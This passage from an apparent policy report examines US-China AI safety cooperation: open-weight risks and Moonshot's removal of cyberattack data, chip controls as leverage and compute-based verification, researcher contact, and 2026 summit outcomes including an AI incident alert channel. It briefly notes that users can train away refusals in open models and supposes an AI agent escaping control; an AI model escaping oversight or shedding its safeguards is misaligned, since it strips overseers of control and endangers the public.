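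Open release probably affects safety more than copying does. Anyone who downloads a model can run it without classifiers and train away its refusals, whichever country it came from. Developers of open-weight models therefore have reason to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model.

Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reported in October that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the improvement, and a user could still train the model on the missing material. But Moonshot accepted a weaker product for the sake of safety while it was behind, which counts against the idea that followers always cut corners. It may also have wanted to avoid the sanctions that American officials had threatened in July.

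### Chip controls as part of an agreement

Washington could offer to relax its chip controls if China agreed to limits on dangerous systems. China has often demanded the controls' removal, so it would value the offer. Writing the controls into law, as some members of Congress want, would weaken this option because a president cannot easily bargain away a statute. The administration has not tried making such an offer. When Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in September, the two sides kept chip controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

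Chips could also help each side check that the other was keeping an agreement. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that compute suits this purpose because governments can detect and count it. Suppose the two countries agreed to train no model with more than 10²⁶ operations. An H100 running at 40% of its top 16-bit speed performs about 3 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days, so

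chips needed to break the limit in 90 days = 10²⁶ / (3 × 10²¹) ≈ 33,000

Inspectors could mostly ignore smaller sites and concentrate on large ones such as Huawei's at Horinger, with its 81,000 H100-equivalents. They would still have to watch for companies that link several small sites or train for longer.

Smuggling would undermine such a system. If a million restricted Nvidia chips have reached China without records, they could fill about 30 secret clusters of that size. Better export enforcement would therefore help the US in a race and also support an agreement. But the controls also work against an agreement by encouraging China to make its own chips, which no American company has counted. An agreement that covered Huawei's output would depend on Chinese records and inspections inside China.

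### Contact between safety researchers

An agreement also needs people on both sides who understand the same risks and trust one another's results. The Justice Department does not prosecute people for publishing safety research, but the fear that its China Initiative caused may deter Chinese-born scientists from joint safety projects. The broader decline in US-China co-authorship suggests that safety research has probably suffered too.

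Sanctions could also hinder safety work with Chinese laboratories. An American researcher can publish a method for testing dangerous models, and a laboratory on the Entity List may read it, but privately giving that laboratory controlled software could require a licence. If Washington froze the assets of Moonshot or DeepSeek over distillation, joint safety testing with them would probably need Treasury permission. Officials could avoid much of this harm by issuing a general licence for safety work when they impose the sanctions.

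Politics can discourage contact even where the law allows it. Transformer reports that when Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for cooperation on AI regulation, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing". China also hinders contact, because the staff American safety researchers would most want to meet now need approval to travel.

### What the two governments have agreed

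At their Beijing summit in May 2026, the United States and China decided to start AI safety talks. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes former American officials who think Washington gains from the talks partly by learning about China's advances and vulnerabilities. Learning about those advances carries a risk, because in Armstrong's model, knowing that a rival is close can increase the pressure to cut corners on safety. Information about accidents and safety tests is more useful for an agreement than information about who is ahead, but details of a serious accident may also reveal who is ahead.

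At the September summit that set up the channel for AI incidents, Trump and Xi also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) points out that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

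Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement he described is broader than the understanding Xi reached with Joe Biden in 2024, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But "involved" could mean anything from choosing each target to approving a computer's list, and neither side can easily inspect the other's weapons software.

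BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reports an agreement to establish "minimum guardrails", and says Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence without defining it precisely. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Trump said at the same gathering that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety.

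The alert channel is the most practical result so far, because it requires neither country to slow down or reveal how its models work. It could stop one government from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate cyberattack. But two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).
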